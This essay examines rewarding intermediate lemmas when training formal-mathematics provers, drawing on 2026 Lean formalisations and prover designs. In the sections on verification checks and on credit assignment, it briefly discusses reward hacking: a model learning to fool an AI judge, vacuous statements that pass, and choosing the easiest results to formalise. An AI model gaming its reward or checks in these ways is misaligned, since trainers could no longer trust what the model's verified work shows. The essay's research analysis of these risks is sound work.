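Imagine a textbook with a numbered list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n and x₁ to x₉. The author picks number e on the list, pₑ, and defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which

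pₑ(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x₉. The author then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if nₑ does. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest exception nₑ. The researchers require a faithful translator to translate the remark when nₑ exists and to refuse when it does not. Such a translator must therefore decide, for every e, whether nₑ exists.

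They show that no program can do this. A result about Hilbert's tenth problem implies that, for every program, the list contains a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. For that polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would not be enough. It could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found an input on which the program never stops. But if the program stops on every input, this search never ends, and the theorem implies that no cleverer method always works. The researchers use more complicated definitions of nₑ to make the problem harder still, without limit.

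Guessing translations until Lean accepts one does not avoid the problem. In one of their examples, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, so nₑ does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then sets r = 1 and proves the algebra, although the textbook's r is undefined.

The theorem has three premises. The translator must handle every polynomial on the list, always give an answer, and refuse whenever the author's expression refers to nothing. The last premise is the most debatable, because a translator can turn the author's assumption into a hypothesis:

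```lean
theorem expand (B : ℕ → Prop) (n : ℕ) (hn : IsLeast {m | B m} n)
    (r : ℚ) (hr : r = 1 / (n + 1)) : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
  ring
```

Here `B m` means that the equation has no solution for m, and `hn` is the hypothesis that n is the smallest such number. The translator didn't have to decide whether such a number exists. If none does, the theorem is vacuous. On this reading, the result shows that no program can always tell whether a statement is vacuous. This is a weaker claim than the impossibility of faithful translation, but it still matters for lemma credit because a trainer doesn't want to reward vacuous lemmas.

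The theorem also does not prevent anyone from checking a particular statement. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, even though no program can solve the halting problem for all programs. Similarly, Mathlib's contributors proved what they needed to know about the zeta function without a general method for deciding whether definitions make sense. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know" or that makes occasional mistakes. For a trainer, the practical limits are the judges' error rates and the cost of expert time.

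### Which checks are cheap enough for training?

A trainer could run the mechanical tests and an AI judge on every lemma before the prover starts. A different judge, which never contributes to the reward, could check a sample of lemmas for signs that the model has learned to fool the first. Experts could read a smaller random sample of the rewarded lemmas, along with any definition that many lemmas share.

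| Check | What it needs | What it misses | Cheap enough for every lemma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | A trusted reference statement | Errors in the reference | Yes, but invented lemmas have no reference |
| Proof of equivalence | A trusted reference statement and a prover | Differences between two theorems that the prover can prove separately | Yes, with a short time limit and the same need for a reference |
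| Probes | An AI model to write and translate probes, and a prover | Differences in convention, and weak statements if the prover is strong | Only with few probes, since each may take 30 seconds |
| Translation back | An AI translator and someone to compare the sentences | Errors that the second translation hides | Yes, if an AI model makes the comparison |
| AI judge | A language model and the relevant context | Between 13% and 65% of misstated statements in the tests above, and possibly more after training against it | Yes |
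| Sanity lemmas | Facts that the right definition should satisfy | Errors that those facts don't touch | No, but worthwhile for shared definitions |
| Vacuity tests and counterexample search | A prover or a program that tries examples | True statements that are weaker than intended | Yes, with a short time limit |
| Expert reading | Someone who knows Lean and the subject | Unstated conventions and errors deep in long definitions | No, only for samples and important theorems |

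## Lemma credit on research mathematics

The last premise of the argument for lemma credit is that people or AI systems can state and prove suitable lemmas before anyone has proved the theorem. How plausible this is depends on the task. A team formalising a known proof already has the lemmas on paper and needs to state them in Lean and fill in the details. When a model works on an open problem, finding the right lemmas is much of the work, and the theorem may turn out to be false.

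### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, is the largest formalisation of a known proof. According to *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days, following Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem of Mazur's soon.

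Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes each theorem on the platform as a separate entry whose statement nobody can edit. An agent can post a proof that imports other entries as lemmas, including unproved ones, which then become tasks for other agents. Once agents have proved all the imported lemmas, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

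Agents can also post disproofs. In a smaller project on the platform, one agent's plan imported a lemma that was false because it lacked a boundary condition. The plan still passed its check, since the theorem did follow from the lemma. A second agent then disproved the lemma, the first agent added the missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

In the Fermat run, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account, reports that this caught several false statements early. But on the last morning, an agent wrote that it had passed a false lemma after arguing one case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before any agent started proving the lemma.

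The platform checks each proof against only the statements it imports, so the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source and then built them as a single Lean project. That build would have failed if the final theorem depended on a `sorry` or an extra axiom. Comparator confirmed that the code proves the intended statement, and nanoda accepted every declaration.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project to formalise a more modern proof, also compiled the code and ran Comparator. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that "it checks out". He adds that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the work, because he was already 99.9% sure that the published proof was right. He is excited by how much an AI system can now formalise, and he expects that new research will soon be formalised as it appears.

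### What lemma credit would have measured

The agents used lemmas as a search aid, and Anthropic does not report training the model on them during the run. But the run shows what lemma credit would have measured on a known proof. An outcome reward would have stayed at zero for almost all of the 11 days, because the agents proved the last open lemma at about 10 p.m. on the final day and the theorem followed within seconds.

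By then they had proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and the final proof uses 97% of them. With a known route, almost every lemma the agents proved was relevant. (This figure leaves out the earlier failed attempts. A lemma can also be part of the final proof without being necessary.)

It would have been much harder to measure how useful each lemma was. The ideal potential for reward shaping is the chance of finishing the proof from the current state, but the agents often couldn't tell how much work remained. On the fourth day, one agent expected a lemma to take days, but another noticed that it depended on a theorem of Ribet's that the project had estimated would take months. On the tenth day, an agent finished a step in a little over two hours that others had expected to take weeks, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part. These agents misjudged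 the remaining work badly even though they were following a published proof, so estimates for an open problem are probably worse.

Rewarding every lemma equally would also have caused problems. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Some lemmas are also weaker than their names suggest. The code's versions of Mazur's and Ribet's theorems are only as strong as this proof needs, and according to the documentation they should not be cited as the general theorems. A trainer who had promised a reward for "Mazur's theorem" could therefore have given it for a special case.

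### Verified results that fall short of the main theorem

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers cover 372 of the about 4,000 open problems the model attempted. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

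About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, the 38 or so mentioned earlier (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. These are natural examples of verified partial results. In the Xena post on Lean checking, Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician on Mastodon, believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis is another such case.

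Buzzard's example is paper 194, on Lech's conjecture. Lech conjectured in 1960 that the multiplicity of a local ring never decreases when one passes to a larger ring in a well-behaved ("flat") way. The multiplicity is a whole number that roughly measures how singular a geometric shape is at a point. The paper presents a proof with no restrictions on the ring's dimension, residue field or characteristic, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement".

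A trainer who rewards formal proofs of Lech's conjecture should give this code no reward, because Lean has not checked the conjecture. Comparator alone wouldn't detect the difference between the corollary and the conjecture. The code Buzzard links to is in a folder of Comparator challenge files, and if a challenge file states the corollary, Comparator can confirm only a proof of the corollary.

Whether the corollary deserves lemma credit depends on its role in proving the conjecture. The code never states the conjecture, so the Lean proof of the corollary cannot rely on it. The corollary may therefore be a step towards the conjecture or a by-product of the same methods. One test would be to write a proof sketch that derives the conjecture from the corollary, then check whether the sketch still works without the corollary. Even if the sketch needed the corollary, it would be unclear how much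 of the difficulty lay in the remaining gaps.

The same release contains a more famous partial result, a proof by OpenAI's model that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This follows from the Riemann hypothesis, whose November proof the previous section described, but does not imply it in any obvious way. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so it is easy to check. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who says that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. A trainer who split the Riemann hypothesis into lemmas beforehand would probably have left this one out.

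The table gives one way to assign credit to results like these, assuming that Lean has checked each one and that its statement is faithful.

| Result | Credit towards the original problem | Credit as a separate task |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the main theorem | Full | Not needed |
| Counterexample | Full, if the trainer also rewards disproofs | Not needed |
| Special case | None, unless a plan for the general case uses it | Yes, if the trainer set it in advance |
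| Corollary 5.4 in the paper on Lech's conjecture | Some, if a checked sketch shows that the conjecture needs it | Yes, if the trainer set it in advance |
| No zeta zeros with real part above 7/8 | None as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, if the trainer set it in advance |

If a model may choose which of a paper's results to formalise, and every accepted result earns the same reward, the model would learn to formalise the easiest one. Setting tasks in advance prevents this, but it would also have denied credit for the zeta result, which is one of the most important in the release. A trainer who wants to reward unexpected discoveries needs somebody to judge their value afterwards, because a kernel cannot.

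### How leading provers learn from very hard problems

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of machine-translated statements. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits into several subgoals, its score is that of the hardest one, so proving the easy subgoals does not compensate for failing on the hard one.

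AlphaProof keeps training while it works on the hardest problems. A language model writes a very large number of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. The prover practises on these and periodically retries the target. Proving a variant earns a reward even if the target remains unproved, but nobody checks that the variant is a step towards proving it. The reward is therefore for solving practice problems, as in *CompassPlay*, and is not partial credit for the target.

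*Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a prover that writes lemmas before it attempts the main theorem. In its most compute-intensive mode, it proposes thousands of conjectures about a problem, tries to prove them and stores the proved ones in a pool. It then selects promising lemmas, partly by how hard they were to prove, and uses them in further attempts at the theorem. The pool aids the search for a proof, while the training reward is 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise, with a penalty that encourages the model to state lemmas. The model therefore gets no reward for proving lemmas when it fails to prove the theorem.

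Harmonic's prover Aristotle breaks a proof in ordinary language into short lemmas and translates them into Lean. It then tries to prove the lemmas by tree search and revises the list according to which ones succeed. On a hard problem, it can also retrain on its own searches before trying again. Each lemma is a separate search target, so it can improve the model before the theorem is proved.

None of these three descriptions includes a bonus for lemmas in a failed proof. Among newer published systems, *Seed-Prover 1.5* comes closer. It rewards a sketch before its lemmas have been proved, but relies on AI graders to judge those lemmas. The Isabelle experiment by Dong and colleagues remains the clearest published case of lemma credit, but it used a far smaller model on much easier theorems.

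Much less is known about the models behind the 2026 results. Anthropic describes the Fermat model as a general-purpose research model and gives its token use, but not its training rewards. OpenAI published estimates of computing time, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but nothing about training rewards. Either company may have rewarded lemmas, or may have used only outcome rewards at a very large scale, so their results are not evidence for or against lemma credit.

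OpenAI's results show that a model can sometimes solve an open problem without being given the lemmas. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says almost all of the results came from a single agent with a single prompt. But the model left about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems unsolved, and an outcome reward would have given it no credit for those.

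### Missing definitions and the cost of formalising

A trainer cannot reward a lemma that nobody can state in Lean. Buzzard reports in Xena's *The Annals Challenge* that his team has formalised the main statements of only about 20% of the papers published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Many of the others need definitions that Mathlib lacks.

AI systems can now write many of the missing definitions. The Fermat agents built modular curves, Hecke algebras and other objects that the proof needed. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes a more selective effort, in which Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to put the core theory of Banach lattices into a reusable library within two months. AI-built libraries are a good answer to the shortage of definitions, but one wrong definition can affect every lemma that uses it. The Fermat run's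 check on its final statement would not protect against such errors if a trainer rewarded intermediate lemmas.

Formalising also takes a lot of compute. The Fermat run produced about six billion tokens of output, including planning and reviewing, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. At that rate, stating and proving one lemma for each of the 8,192 attempts in a training round like that of Ren and colleagues would take about 1.7 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the Fermat total.

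Most lemmas need far less work than that, and formalisation has quickly become easier and cheaper. Taylor writes that formalising a paper with AI was "far from trivial" in February 2026 but much easier by November. Chen and colleagues report that six agents formalised a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines on about $400 of subscriptions. An earlier system had spent an estimated $100,000 on 130,000 lines for another textbook. The two costs are not directly comparable, because the newer project paid a flat subscription price, while the earlier one paid per token. The newer project also had better models. Even so, cost looks like a temporary obstacle, at least for mathematics that already has a written proof.

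### True lemmas on a doomed route

Easier formalisation does not help a model choose the right lemmas. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 78 are counterexamples to conjectures. Any plan to prove one of those conjectures would have included at least one false lemma, so the proof could not have been completed, but lemma credit would still have rewarded a model for each of the others it proved.

A trainer can reduce this risk by also rewarding disproofs, as AlphaProof does, but a proof plan can fail even when the theorem is true. On the third day of the Fermat run, one agent pointed out that another's plan relied on a false claim about denominators. The second agent agreed and dropped the plan, noting that the statement it had planned to prove might still be true. Lemmas proved for such a plan can be correct and relevant to it but contribute nothing to the eventual proof.

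The usual reply is that good lemmas survive a failed attempt. Anthropic's failed early attempts supplied about 7% of the final Fermat proof, excluding boilerplate. Wiles is a more striking example. After a reviewer found a gap in his 1993 proof, he spent a year trying to repair it and finally succeeded with an approach he had earlier abandoned.

These examples show that work from a failed attempt can be valuable, but not how often it is. In both, somebody eventually proved the theorem. There are no comparable figures for the lemmas that mathematicians and AI systems produce while working on problems they never solve. The examples also suggest that a lemma's value may become clear only much later, whereas training a model requires a reward soon after the attempt.

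Taylor offers better evidence that people can state useful lemmas before they have a complete proof. He writes that a typical paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations divides into five or six largely independent parts. His group formalises parts of a proof as "checkpoints", which allow them to take bigger risks elsewhere. Experts in an established field often know which estimates they will need before they can prove them all. Lemma credit seems most promising for problems like these, where the method is familiar but the details are hard. It is much less useful when nobody knows which method will work.

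### The case against formalising in haste

A reward for accepted lemmas also affects what kind of mathematics a model writes. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues support large-scale formalisation and the use of AI in it, but warn against calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They write, "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". They worry that libraries nobody uses would waste millions of dollars, discourage better research and make it hard to start again.

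Their main example is a project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written formalisation of the results. The original team found cleaning up this code more trouble than it was worth, so it discarded the code and wrote its own, still with AI assistance. They also think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. They see more value in OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, where the written proof is mostly incomprehensible and the machine check gave people a reason to believe it.

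In Anthropic's September announcement, Buzzard had said that AI formalisations are "now robust enough to be built upon". The two judgements are compatible. The agents built thousands of theorems on one another during the run, but other people may have little reason to build on the result. The code is also fragile. When the team updated it to a newer version of Lean, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs.

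This warning applies more to libraries than to training. A trainer can throw away millions of ugly proofs once the model has learned from them, and a lemma doesn't have to be elegant to provide a useful reward. But Mathlib's contributors usually want the general statement, proved once, and a reward that treats a clumsy special case the same as a general lemma doesn't train a model to write the general one.

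Prove2Me instead gives contributors credit both for proving an open theorem and for proposing a statement that other proofs later import. This encourages people and agents to write statements that others can use. As a training reward, it would have the weaknesses of any reward for reuse, since the most frequently imported statement may be trivial. It would also need a rule for unfinished proofs. In the cube project, for example, another proof had already imported the false lemma when an agent disproved it.
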